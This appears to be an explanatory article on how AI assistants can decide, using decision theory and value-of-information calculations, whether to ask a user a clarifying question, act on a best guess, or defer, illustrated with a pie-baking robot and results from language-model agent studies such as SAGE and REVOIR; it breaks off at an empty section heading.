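# When an AI assistant should ask, act or wait while unsure what a person wants

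## What choice does an assistant face when it is unsure what a person wants?

People give robots and AI systems instructions that leave a lot out. Someone might ask for a pie without naming the filling, or for a computer program without saying how it should handle faulty input. The assistant has to settle these missing details, and at each step it can ask the person now, act on what it already knows, or do other work and leave the question until the answer matters. Researchers in AI and robotics study this choice with decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. They measure a spoiled result and an unwelcome interruption in the same unit, so that an assistant can weigh one against the other.

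### A pie for Alice

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, describes a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, an example Shah repeated on the podcast TalkRL. The robot does not know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and it cannot reach her while she is at the office. But the crust is the same for all three pies, so the robot can make the crust, wait for Alice to get home, ask her about the filling and then finish the pie.

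Adding numbers to the example, and a telephone on Alice's desk, makes the trade-offs exact. The robot thinks Alice wants apple with probability 0.6 and cherry with probability 0.4, and these are the only options. The right filling is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 0. The robot makes the crust in step 1, which is the same for both pies, and adds the filling in step 2. Alice is at work during step 1 and at home during step 2. Asking her a question subtracts 3 from the pie's value if she is at work and 1 if she is at home, but uses up no baking step. Each step of delay, in which the robot leaves the pie alone, subtracts 1.

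### Reward and belief

The 10 and the 0 are rewards, which are numbers for how good an outcome is for the person the assistant helps. The unit is arbitrary, as long as deductions use it too. If the right pie has a reward of 10 and each call to the office deducts 3, Alice would accept three calls to get the right pie instead of the wrong one, but not four.

The robot knows how to make both pies but not which one Alice prefers. Under one possible reward function, an apple pie scores 10 and a cherry pie 0, and under the other, the scores are reversed. Each is a candidate reward, meaning a reward function that the assistant still thinks the person might have. The assistant's belief is the set of probabilities it gives to the candidates, here 0.6 and 0.4.

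The assistant uses Bayes' rule to update its belief when it sees new evidence. For each candidate reward, it multiplies the current probability by the probability of seeing that evidence if the candidate were the true one, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the robot finds fresh cherries in the fridge. Alice would have bought them with probability 0.9 if she wanted a cherry pie and 0.3 if she wanted an apple pie, since she also eats cherries as a snack. Apple then gets 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and cherry gets 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. After rescaling, the belief is one third apple and two thirds cherry. Cherry is now more likely than apple, but the robot is still far from sure.

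A truthful answer from Alice works by the same rule and leaves no doubt at all. She would say "cherry" with probability 1 if she wanted cherry and with probability 0 if she wanted apple, so one word takes the belief to certainty. (The fridge in the pie task proper is empty, and the belief stays at 0.6 and 0.4 until Alice speaks.)

An episode is one task from start to finish. Alice's wish does not change during an episode, so whatever the robot learns in step 1 still holds in step 2. The robot aims to maximize the expected total reward for the episode. The total is the pie's value minus the penalties for questions and delay, and the robot averages it over the candidate rewards, weighting each by how likely it believes that candidate is.

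### The assistance game

In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) describe nearly the same problem. At the start of each episode, a person picks a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to find on a computer. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but not the goal. The two take turns, and the assistant may pass. Fern and colleagues called this a hidden-goal Markov decision process, after the standard model of step-by-step choice in which the next state of the world depends only on the current state and the action. They tested assistants based on this model in two game-like computer environments with human subjects and on the folder problem, and the assistants saved users substantial work.

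The person in this model is a fixed policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state under each goal. The rule need not be a good one, but it does not respond to how much the assistant has understood. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed that by making the person a second player, who can choose to teach. Their model, now better known as an assistance game, is one in which a person and an assistant share a reward that only the person knows. It has these parts:

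| Part | What it is | In the pie task |
|---|---|---|
| Players | A person and an assistant | Alice and the robot |
| States | The facts about the world that matter to the task | How far the pie has got; whether Alice is at work or at home |
| Actions | One set for each player | Robot: make the crust, add apple, add cherry, ask, wait. Alice: answer, or carry on with her day |
| Transition rule | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | Making the crust leads to a finished crust, and so on |
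| Reward parameter, θ | A hidden quantity that picks out the true reward among the candidates | Apple or cherry |
| Shared reward | A number that depends on the state, both actions and θ | The worth of the pie, less the costs of questions and delay |
| Starting distribution | The probabilities of the first state and of θ, which both players know | Apple 0.6, cherry 0.4 |
| Discount factor, γ | A number from 0 to 1 that shrinks later rewards | 1, so that later rewards count in full |

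Play begins with a chance draw of the first state and of θ. The person observes θ and the assistant does not. At each time t both players see the state sₜ and choose their actions, aᴴₜ for the human and aᴿₜ for the robot. Each sees what the other did, the world moves to its next state, and the process repeats. The best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ),

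which is the discounted sum of the shared rewards.

Sharing a person's reward is different from having the same desires. A robot that watches people in the morning will infer that they want coffee, but as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, it shouldn't want coffee itself. In an assistance game, the robot has one aim from the beginning, which is to get the person the highest reward, and learning about θ helps it do this better. It gets no extra reward for learning, so a question is useful to the pie-baking robot only if it helps the robot bake a better pie.

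Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, credit both of these earlier works with introducing assistance games. For years afterwards, researchers applied the model only to toy problems with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues applied it to the block-building game Minecraft, where their assistant helps a player build one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures, though it is not shown a plan. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games that a person and an assistant play repeatedly.

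### From two players to one

A person who can teach is harder to plan for. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a woman makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, she very slightly prefers staples. If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot takes this for a clear preference and makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot responds by making 50 of each, worth 50. Her best action therefore depends on what the robot will conclude from it, and the robot's conclusion depends on why it thinks she acted.

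Most of this difficulty goes away if the assistant uses a fixed model of the person, as in Fern and colleagues' work. Laidlaw and colleagues, crediting Shah's 2020 paper, note that the game then becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is a decision problem for a single actor who sees only part of the state of the world. The conversion takes four steps.

1. Write down the person's policy, that is, the probability of each of her actions for every state and every value of θ. Alice's policy is simple. When the robot asks, she names the filling she wants, and otherwise she does nothing.
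2. Move θ into the state. The full state is now a pair, (s, θ). The robot sees s and never sees θ, which stays the same for the whole episode.
3. Treat the person's behaviour as part of the environment. Alice's reply stops being a move by another player and becomes an event whose probability depends on the hidden θ, much as a thermometer reading depends on the temperature inside a joint of meat.
4. Let the assistant choose its actions from the visible state and its belief about θ. A classic result on POMDPs guarantees that it loses nothing by ignoring the rest of the history. It makes no difference whether the robot got to 0.6 from Alice's past orders or from the habits of the neighbourhood.

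After this, a question is one more action on the robot's list. Making the crust changes the kitchen but reveals nothing about θ. Asking Alice carries a penalty of 3 or 1 and gives the robot an observation that depends on θ, without changing the kitchen. The robot compares whole plans, some with a question and some without, and picks the one with the highest expected total reward, so it needs no special rule for when to ask. On TalkRL, Shah described learning about the reward as an instrumental action in this sense, because the assistant does it when it predicts better results later.

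The problem is still hard to compute after the reduction. An exact solution has to cover every belief the assistant might come to hold, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the length of the task. Fern and colleagues proved that the hidden-goal problem is PSPACE-complete, even when the effect of every action is certain. Nobody knows a fast general method for problems in this class. The pie example has only two candidates and two steps, so it can be solved by hand, but large applications rely on approximation.

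I think the main weakness in practice would be an error in the model of the person or in the list of candidates.

Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a coffee robot that learns from its owner's daily orders. The owner usually likes rich drinks but sometimes orders a light one to keep to a weekly calorie budget. None of the robot's candidate rewards includes the budget, so the robot attributes the light orders to morning carelessness, "corrects" them, and ends up serving only rich drinks. Bayes' rule can't fix this, because it only shifts probability among the candidates the robot already has. A robot that has only considered apple and cherry has the same problem if Alice wants blueberry, at least until it asks a question open enough for her to mention blueberry.

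### Ask, act or defer

In the pie task, the robot can ask now, act now or defer. If it asks now, it calls Alice at work before it starts and learns which filling she wants, with a penalty of 3 for the interruption. If it acts now, it makes the crust and adds apple, the likelier filling, without asking her. This carries no interruption penalty but leaves a 0.4 chance of making the wrong pie. If it defers, it makes the crust while she is at work, asks her when she gets home, and adds the filling she names, with a penalty of 1.

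A robot can defer a question and keep working in the meantime. If it instead does nothing until Alice comes home, it still has to make the crust then, so it finishes later. The last action in the deferred plan depends on an answer that the robot does not yet have. The robot can still settle on this plan in step 1, because its model of Alice includes how she will reply under each candidate reward.

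Hadfield-Menell analyses a related choice in which waiting is not an option. A robot considering a particular action can ask a person to approve it, carry it out at once, or switch itself off. If the robot is certain of the reward, it expects to gain nothing by asking. If it is uncertain and expects the person to judge well, asking is the best option, but it becomes less worthwhile as the person becomes more prone to mistakes. The choice in the example of Alice's pie also depends on the assistant's uncertainty and the quality of the answer, as well as on when the assistant asks.

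In two-phase reward learning, the assistant asks all its questions first, forms a fixed estimate of the reward, and then acts on it. A robot built this way could not make a pie crust first and ask about the filling afterwards.

A robot that can choose when to ask a question must weigh the burden of asking against the value of information. This value is the expected gain in reward from choosing after an answer instead of before it, leaving out the burden of asking.

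## How does an assistant work out whether a question is worth asking?

Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, worked out the mathematics of the value of information in 1961 for problems such as whether to pay for another sample, and Ronald Howard's paper "Information Value Theory" followed in 1966. In the notation of the pie task, the value of a question q is

VoI(q) = Σ_y P(y) · max_a E[R(a, θ) | y] − max_a E[R(a, θ)].

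Here y is a possible answer, a is an action the assistant could take, and θ is the hidden preference. For each possible answer, the assistant finds the action that would then be best and its expected reward. The first term is the average of these rewards, weighted by the probability of each answer. The second term is the expected reward of the best action it could take now. If the first term exceeds the second by more than c, the penalty for asking, the assistant asks the question.

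Suppose Alice is home and the crust is ready. If the robot adds apple without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. If it asks, it will hear "apple" with probability 0.6 and "cherry" with probability 0.4, and either way it can make a pie worth 10. The answer is therefore worth 10 − 6 = 4. Asking her at home subtracts 1, so the net gain is 3.

After subtracting 3 for the call, phoning the office would have left a net gain of 1. That is positive, so calling is better than never asking, but the formula doesn't compare asking now with asking later.

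### How sure is sure enough?

The same numbers determine when the robot should stop asking. Let p be the probability of the more likely filling. Acting now earns 10p on average and a true answer guarantees 10, so the answer is worth 10(1 − p). Asking reduces the reward by 1, so the robot should ask as long as 10(1 − p) is greater than 1, which means p is below 0.9. Once p passes 0.9, it should add the more likely filling without asking Alice.

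More generally, if the right choice earns d more than a wrong one and the person answers truthfully, the assistant should act once p reaches 1 − c/d. This threshold rises with the stakes and falls as the penalty for asking grows. With a penalty of 3, the robot needs to be only 70% sure to act without asking. If the pie were for a wedding and the right filling were worth 100, it would need to be 99% sure before it skipped a question with a penalty of 1.

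One mistake can also be much worse than another. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that Alice wants apple, but there is a 5% chance that apples make her ill, in which case an apple pie has a reward of −90. Making the apple pie now earns 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 on average, and making the cherry pie earns even less. A true answer still secures 10, so it is worth 5, compared with 0.5 in the original task at the same confidence. Always acting at 95% confidence would therefore be a mistake here, although it works in the original task.

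### Why a free answer cannot hurt on average

Most evidence is weaker than a truthful answer from Alice. In the fridge example, before the robot opens the door, the chance of finding fresh cherries is still 0.9 if she wants cherry pie and 0.3 if she wants apple. Looking inside is like asking a question that carries no penalty and getting an imperfect answer. The table splits the expected reward of each pie by what the robot finds.

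| What the robot finds | Apple pie | Cherry pie | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherries (probability 0.54) | 1.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| No cherries (probability 0.46) | 4.2 | 0.4 | 4.2 |
| Total | 6.0 | 4.0 | 7.8 |

Each cell is 10 times the probability that the robot finds what's in that row and Alice wants the pie in that column. A robot that doesn't look has to commit to one column, and the better column adds up to 6. A robot that looks can choose the better column in each row, which earns 7.8, so looking is worth 1.8. No evidence about the filling can be worth more than 4, the value of knowing for certain.

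The robot can't expect to lose by looking, since it could ignore what it found and make the apple pie in both rows, which earns the same 6. Choosing the best option in each row earns at least as much. This is the main step in a theorem usually credited to the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1967. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, explains that choosing now earns the maximum of an average, while choosing after the answer earns the average of the maxima, which is never smaller. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument back to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey had also proved a similar result in a note he never published.

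The value of asking is zero if the same action is best whatever the answer. Asking Alice about her day at work may be polite, but it can't improve the pie if her answer has no bearing on the filling.

The theorem is about averages, so a true answer can still do harm in a particular case. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) gives an example in which the weather is equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying indoors is worth 8. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, or 7 on average, so a person with no further information stays in. If she learns that it isn't raining, the average for going out rises to 10 and she goes. But if it is windy, she gets 6 instead of the 8 she would have had indoors. The information is still worth having in advance, because it raises her expected value from 8 to 9.33. She has a 2/3 chance of learning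 that it isn't raining and going out for an average of 10, and a 1/3 chance of learning that it is raining and staying in for 8.

The proof assumes that the answer is free, that what the chooser learns is true, and that she updates by Bayes' rule and then picks the best action. It calculates the value of asking as an average under her earlier probabilities. It also assumes that the possible pieces of evidence form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true in every possible case. Pettigrew gives an example without a partition. Four states, numbered 1 to 4 in a circle, are equally likely, and the chooser's evidence rules out only the state opposite the true one. If the true state is 1, she learns that it is 4, 1 or 2. Two of those three are even, so she accepts a bet on "even" that pays 4 if she is right and loses 6 if she is wrong. She loses, and the same reasoning leads her to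 a losing bet on "even" or "odd" in every state. She would have done better to learn nothing and refuse to bet.

Schwarz adds cases in which finding out changes what the options are worth. Someone who reads a plot summary before choosing between a crime novel and a biography has spoiled the novel. An assistant would do the same if it asked Alice about the filling of a pie meant as a surprise, so its designer would have to count the lost surprise as part of the cost of the question. The theorem can also fail if the chooser has only a range of probabilities in place of exact ones, as Bradley and Steele (2016) show in *Can free evidence be bad?*

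The theorem still holds when a person's answers are unreliable. If Alice sometimes says "apple" when she means cherry, and the robot's model has the right error rate, her answer is weaker evidence, like the cherries in the fridge. But her answer can mislead the robot if it treats a slip of the tongue as certain.

### Information gain is a different quantity

Many systems choose questions by information gain, which is the expected fall in uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Entropy depends only on probabilities, not rewards.

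Suppose Alice has eight plates and the robot thinks she is equally likely to want the pie on any of them. Asking about the plate removes log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty. Asking about the filling removes only 0.97 bits, because there are two fillings and the robot already thinks apple is more likely. An assistant that picks the question with the most information gain will ask about the plate first. But if Alice would be equally happy with any plate, that answer is worth nothing and the robot loses 1 by asking, while the answer about the filling is worth 4.

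Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to information gain in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Information gain is still used, for example in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), which applies it to language-model agents that use software tools. It is attractive because a designer doesn't have to say how much each mistake matters. This shortcut is reasonable when every detail in the list of candidates affects the result about equally, but it goes wrong when some details, such as the filling, matter much more than others, such as the plate.

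### Looking only one question ahead

The formula values a question as if the assistant had to act right after hearing the answer, which can make a useful question look worthless. Suppose the robot can cook a safe dish worth 6, or a special dish worth 10 if it has both the sauce and the spice Alice prefers and 0 otherwise. There are two sauces and two spices. Alice is equally likely to prefer either sauce and either spice, and the two preferences are independent.

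| What the robot knows | Special dish, best attempt | Safe dish | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 | 6 | 6 |
| The sauce only | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 6 | 6 |
| The sauce and the spice | 10 | 6 | 10 |

After hearing only one answer, the robot would still cook the safe dish, so the formula gives each question a value of 0. A robot that looks only one step ahead therefore never asks either. But the two answers together are worth 4. If asking each question subtracts 1, the robot should ask both, for a net gain of 2.

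Guessing games have the same problem. Suppose 100 animals are equally likely, half of them are mammals, and a player scores 1 point for a right guess and loses 0.05 for each question. The chance of guessing right at the start is 1 in 100, and after any yes-or-no question it is 2 in 100 on average. "Is it a mammal?" leaves 50 candidates either way, while "Is it an alpaca?" gives a sure win once in 100 games and a 1-in-99 guess in the rest. Both questions therefore have a one-step value of 0.01, so a player who judged them by that value would not ask anything. But seven questions that each halve the list are enough to find nearly any animal, for a total loss of 0.35. Information gain does better here because it is 1 bit for the mammal question and only 0.08 bits for the alpaca question.

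If its probabilities are right, an assistant that looks one step ahead does at least as well on average as one that acts at once, because it asks only when the expected benefit of the next answer alone outweighs the burden of asking. It can still stop asking too early or pick a poor question. Evaluating sequences of questions would address this, but the number of cases grows exponentially with each step, which is also what makes any POMDP hard to solve. With five possible questions and two answers to each, there are 10 cases to consider one step ahead and 1,000 at three steps. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues therefore limit how far ahead they look.

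### The rule in language-model agents

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, applied the one-step rule to agents built on large language models. They did no extra training. Before each turn, the agent makes the calculation by prompting the model:

1. The model assigns probabilities to a list of candidates, such as possible diseases or a traveller's possible views on price.
2. It proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
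3. For each question, it predicts what the user would reply under each candidate.
4. The agent adds an imagined reply to the conversation, and the model estimates the probabilities again. The agent works out the best expected reward under these new probabilities.
5. The agent averages over the replies and subtracts the best reward available now and the cost of asking. It asks the question with the highest result if that is above zero, and otherwise it acts.

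Dong and colleagues used two guessing games to vary the stakes. In one, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals for a reward of 1. In the other, it had to pick one of 15 diseases, starting from real conversations between doctors and patients, for a reward of 10. In a third task, the agent saw five of a traveller's past choices and had to predict which of three new flights they would prefer. In a fourth, the agent shopped online using a request from which the experimenters had removed details such as size and colour.

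The experimenters compared the rule with four alternatives. One agent never asked, one asked a fixed number of questions, and one was told to ask when it needed to. The last kept asking until its stated confidence reached a threshold, which they had to tune for each task. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two models from 2025.

Dong and colleagues report that the rule matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, the rule scored 14.14 on the two guessing games combined, and the best confidence threshold scored 11.49. This combined score counts ten animal games for every diagnosis and cannot exceed 20. An agent that used every question it was allowed scored slightly higher than the rule, at 14.40, but it dropped to 6.00 when the penalty rose to 0.05, while the rule still scored about 9.1. On the flights, with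 a penalty of 0.01, the rule scored 0.35 with 1.5 questions on average, and the best fixed policies needed three or four questions to reach 0.32. In the shop, with GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.05, never asking scored 0.54 and the rule scored 0.52.

One of the medical conversations shows why a confidence threshold is a poor substitute for this rule. After nine questions, the model was 90% confident that the patient had irritable bowel syndrome, and an agent with a 90% threshold would have stopped at that wrong diagnosis. Under the rule, another question was worth 0.70, more than the 0.05 penalty for asking it, so the agent continued and reached the correct diagnosis, constipation, after 13 questions. With a reward of 10 and a penalty of 0.05, the formula 1 − c/d gives a threshold of 99.5% for a fully reliable answer.

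Using Gemini on the guessing games, Dong and colleagues also raised the penalty for asking in steps and compared the rule with the best result from any tuned alternative.

| Cost per question | One-step rule | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (act at 90% confidence) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (act at 90% confidence) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (always ask five questions) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (act at 50% confidence) |
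| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never ask) |

The rule is clearly ahead at low and middling costs but falls behind at the two highest. In the last row it scores −0.96, which is worse than never asking. The rule allows the agent never to ask, so with correct probabilities its expected score should be no lower than that of never asking. The result suggests that the agent overestimated what its questions were worth.

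The experiments also simplify the problem. The agent chooses from fixed lists of actions and closed questions, and in the guessing games the experimenters set the rewards, so the model didn't have to judge how serious a mistake would be. Every question carries the same penalty, although a tenth question probably annoys people more than a first. Dong and colleagues treat measuring that burden as an open problem.

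### Questions about missing tool settings

An agent's uncertainty is more structured when it works through software tools. A tool for sending messages, for example, needs a recipient, a number and a text, and the agent can list which of these the user has left open. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) uses this structure to calculate the expected value of perfect information, which is the value of information when an answer fully settles the question.

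Their agent, SAGE, lists possible tool calls and gives each a probability. A setting the user has specified counts as certain. If a setting is open and has n possible values, each value gets a probability of 1/n. The agent treats the settings as independent and multiplies their probabilities to get the probability of the whole call. The value of a question is the expected rise in the probability of the best call. Measuring value this way amounts to giving a reward of 1 for the exact call the user wanted and 0 for any other.

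In one example, a user asks SAGE to call "Alex from work" and to text Maya. Only one of the two contacts called Alex has a work number, so a question about Alex would be worth nothing. Maya has a home number and a work number, each with a probability of 0.5 of being the one the user wants. An answer would raise the probability of the right number to 1, so the question is worth 0.5. SAGE asks which number to use for Maya and calls Alex without asking.

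SAGE's penalty for asking works differently from Alice's. The first question about any setting has no penalty, and the penalty grows with each repeated question about the same setting. SAGE stops asking when the value of the best question, after the penalty, is less than a tenth of the probability of its best current guess. This keeps it from asking about the same setting over and over, but neither the penalty nor the threshold depends on whether the user is busy.

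Suri and colleagues tested SAGE on ClarifyBench, their own set of tasks involving 92 tools, with a language model playing the user. The results below are for ambiguous requests, with GPT-4o as the underlying model.

| Method | Correct tool calls | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent that can ask questions | 42.9% | 2.68 |
| Questions chosen by information gain | 45.6% | 3.42 |
| Agent prompted with the tools' settings | 55.7% | 2.56 |
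| SAGE | 59.7% | 1.39 |

SAGE got more calls right than the method based on information gain while asking fewer than half as many questions. The comparison doesn't test the two formulas alone, since SAGE also works directly with the list of settings. An agent that simply had those settings in its prompt came within about four points of SAGE, but asked nearly twice as many questions. SAGE still asked an average of 1.08 unnecessary questions per task when the request was already complete.

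The same probabilities can help to train a model. Suri and colleagues rewarded a small model more for calling a tool when one call was clearly the most likely, and more for asking when no call was. Its accuracy at choosing whether to call a tool, ask, decline or simply reply rose from 36.5% to 65.2%. Training without weighting the rewards this way raised it to 55.0%.

SAGE's main weakness is that its reward of 1 or 0 counts every wrong call the same. Someone who says "cancel my subscription" may want to pause it or end it for good. Ending it by mistake is much harder to undo than pausing it by mistake, but SAGE can't give that mistake more weight.

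### When the probabilities are wrong

A model is well calibrated if events it assigns a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. The value-of-information formula uses the assistant's probabilities without correcting them, so poor calibration leads to poor decisions about whether to ask.

Suppose the robot is 95% sure that Alice wants apple, but people in her position want apple only 60% of the time. It values her answer at 0.5, less than the 1 it would lose by asking, so it makes the apple pie and earns 6 on average. Asking would have earned 9. If the robot is instead 60% sure when it should be 95% sure, it asks and earns 9, where acting would have earned 9.5 on average. Overconfidence loses 3 here and underconfidence only 0.5. Overconfidence can do more harm because skipping a question can lead to the full loss from a wrong choice, while a needless question loses only the amount deducted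 for asking. An error does no harm if it doesn't change whether the robot asks. For example, the robot asks at both 60% and 75% confidence.

This makes overconfidence the greater worry, and language models are prone to it. *Towards Agents That Know When They Don't Know* describes agents that often give fluent but overconfident results when working with biomedical tables. Dong and colleagues found their models reasonably well calibrated on animals but less so on diseases, where mistakes are more serious.

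A second problem is that the assistant's probabilities may shift inconsistently when it imagines an answer. Bayes' rule requires the probabilities after each possible answer to average out to the probability before it, but a model that re-estimates them from a prompt isn't guaranteed to meet this requirement. Suppose the robot gives apple a probability of 0.6 and imagines asking about the plate. If the model then returns 0.9 for apple whichever plate Alice names, the formula gives the question a value of 9 − 6 = 3, although her answer has nothing to do with the filling. A developer can test for this by checking whether the imagined probabilities average out to the original one.

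Something similar may have happened in Dong and colleagues' animal game. In one printed conversation, the model had 5% confidence in its best guess, and the agent put the value of a question at 0.26. With three possible replies (yes, no and maybe), a question can at most triple the chance of a right guess, from 5% to 15%, so it would be worth at most 0.10. The agent's two figures may come from different prompts, but 0.26 is far above that limit. The inflated estimates probably helped when the penalty for each question was small, because an agent using an exact one-step calculation would have stopped asking almost at once. With a penalty of 0.20 per question, they would lead the agent to ask questions worth less than the penalty.

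SAGE gives every open value the same probability instead of relying on the model's own confidence. This protects it from an overconfident model, but it also ignores evidence about which values are more likely. If 19 of Alice's last 20 pies had been apple, a robot using equal probabilities would still value her answer at 5 and ask, even though the answer was worth about 0.5.

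## When is it better to act and be corrected than to ask?

The robot could make an apple pie and see whether Alice objects, instead of asking her about the filling. Her objection would be a correction, which is feedback a person gives unasked after seeing what the assistant did. If there are only two possible fillings, the robot learns as much from a correction as it would from an answer, and Alice has to correct it only if it guessed wrong.

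Suppose Alice is home, the crust is ready, and she would notice a wrong pie at once. Let k be the total reward lost to a correction, including her time, the wasted apples and the wait for another pie. If the robot asks first, it earns 10 − 1 = 9. If it adds apple without asking, it earns 10 with probability 0.6 and 10 − k with probability 0.4, which averages 10 − 0.4k. Acting is better when 0.4k is less than 1, or k is below 2.5. Acting can be better even when a correction reduces the reward more than a question does, because the robot loses 1 every time it asks but needs correcting only 40% of the time it acts.

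More generally, if the best guess is right with probability p and the loss from asking is c, the assistant should act when (1 − p)k is less than c. This means p must be above 1 − c/k, which is the earlier threshold with k in place of d, the loss from a wrong choice. At k = 2, the robot needs to be only 50% sure of the filling to act, compared with 90% when the pie is final. An assistant can therefore reword a paragraph when it is only modestly confident, since the user can easily change it back, but it should be much surer before it sends an email.

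### Mistakes that go unnoticed

Now suppose k = 1, but the pie comes in a closed box and Alice sometimes takes it to a party without looking inside. She notices only 80% of wrong pies in time. The expected loss from guessing is

0.4 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10) = 1.12,

so the robot should ask, which costs 1. If she noticed every wrong pie, guessing would lose only 0.4. Unnoticed mistakes affect just 8% of pies, but they account for 0.8 of the 1.12. With k = 1, Alice would have to notice more than five in six wrong pies for guessing to be better. Even if corrections were free, she would have to notice more than three in four.

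Alice's silence is also only partial evidence that the robot guessed right. If she takes the box and says nothing, the probability that she wanted apple rises from 0.6 to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2), or about 0.88. A robot that treats silence as approval will overestimate how often it guesses right.

### An assistant that expects corrections

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built corrections into a language-model assistant called REVOIR, short for Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning. It requires no training and represents what the user might mean as a short list of guesses in plain language, each with a weight. If a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, one guess might be that they mean the 1947 film and another that they mean the 1994 remake. In the question-answering tests, the model proposes five guesses, scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation,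 and rescales the scores to add up to 1. It uses these weights instead of applying Bayes' rule exactly, which would require a probability for everything a user could mean.

At each turn, the assistant compares two values:

1. **The value of asking.** The model writes several questions and imagines the replies to each, much as Dong and colleagues' agent does. Instead of choosing from a fixed list of actions, it then drafts the answer it would give and scores that draft against its guesses. The value is the average score, less the cost to the user of reading the question and writing a reply.
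2. **The value of acting.** The model drafts an answer now and scores it in the same way. If the user can correct it, the assistant adds the expected gain from a second attempt:

V(act) = R(now) + P(correction) × (R(after correction) − cost of correction).

The assistant asks only if asking is worth more than acting. In the pie task with k = 1, acting is worth 6 + 0.4 × (10 − 1) = 9.6 and asking is worth 9, so the assistant would add apple.

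To save computation, REVOIR sets the chance of a correction at 1 minus the weight of its most likely guess. For the pie, that gives 0.4, which is right only if Alice notices every mistake. If she notices 80% of them, acting is worth 8.88, which is less than asking. The shortcut would still give 9.6, so the assistant would guess when it should ask.

### Results on ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 questions that each have several possible meanings. A language model played a user who had one meaning in mind, and a language model also graded the final answer from 0 to 1. In one version of the test, the assistant's first answer was final. In the other, the user could accept the answer or correct it, up to five times. Messages carried no penalty up to a word limit, and beyond that the penalty grew with length. The researchers ran REVOIR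 with seven different word limits.

The table gives results for a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. The first two methods had limits of 300 words for the assistant's messages and 150 for the user's. ReAct, a common method, prompts a model to reason in words before each action but doesn't calculate the value of asking a question.

| Method | Questions, first answer final | Score | Questions + corrections, when allowed | Score |
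|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.18 | 0.550 | 2.40 + 1.23 | 0.569 |
| Same system, using information gain | 8.18 | 0.529 | 7.77 + 1.48 | 0.556 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low enough | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 + 1.95 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 + 0.64 | 0.568 |

Once the user could correct it, REVOIR asked fewer than half as many questions. Questions and corrections together fell from 5.18 to 3.63 per conversation, while the totals for the other three methods rose. REVOIR's total fell at six of the seven word limits and rose at the tightest, from 1.94 to 2.24.

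REVOIR and ReAct scored nearly the same when corrections were possible, so REVOIR's advantage was mostly that it required less effort from the user. But it needed far more computation. With the same limits and no corrections, REVOIR processed about 20,900 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), compared with 2,600 for ReAct.

REVOIR gave better answers than ReAct on two stronger models, GPT-5.4-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, when the first answer was final. Giving GPT-5.4-mini more time to reason did not solve the problem, and the ReAct version asked very few questions when the reasoning setting was above low.

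When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had more than minimal time to reason, it unexpectedly did better by simply answering than by using any method that asked questions. Its answer about Santa listed the actors from several versions of the film, and the grader did not penalize extra length. Covering every meaning avoids both asking and being corrected, but the user then has to find the relevant line.

The simulated user is a weak point in these tests, because real users may give REVOIR fewer corrections. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tried an inattentive simulated user, which gave replies such as "I don't remember exactly" 20% of the time, and REVOIR still performed well. But giving a useless reply is different from accepting a wrong answer, which a small check with nine people suggests is common. These people read logged conversations, learned what the user had meant, and judged whether the last answer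 would have satisfied them. They accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected. Six of those looked satisfactory but conflicted with the intended meaning.

### Results on household tasks

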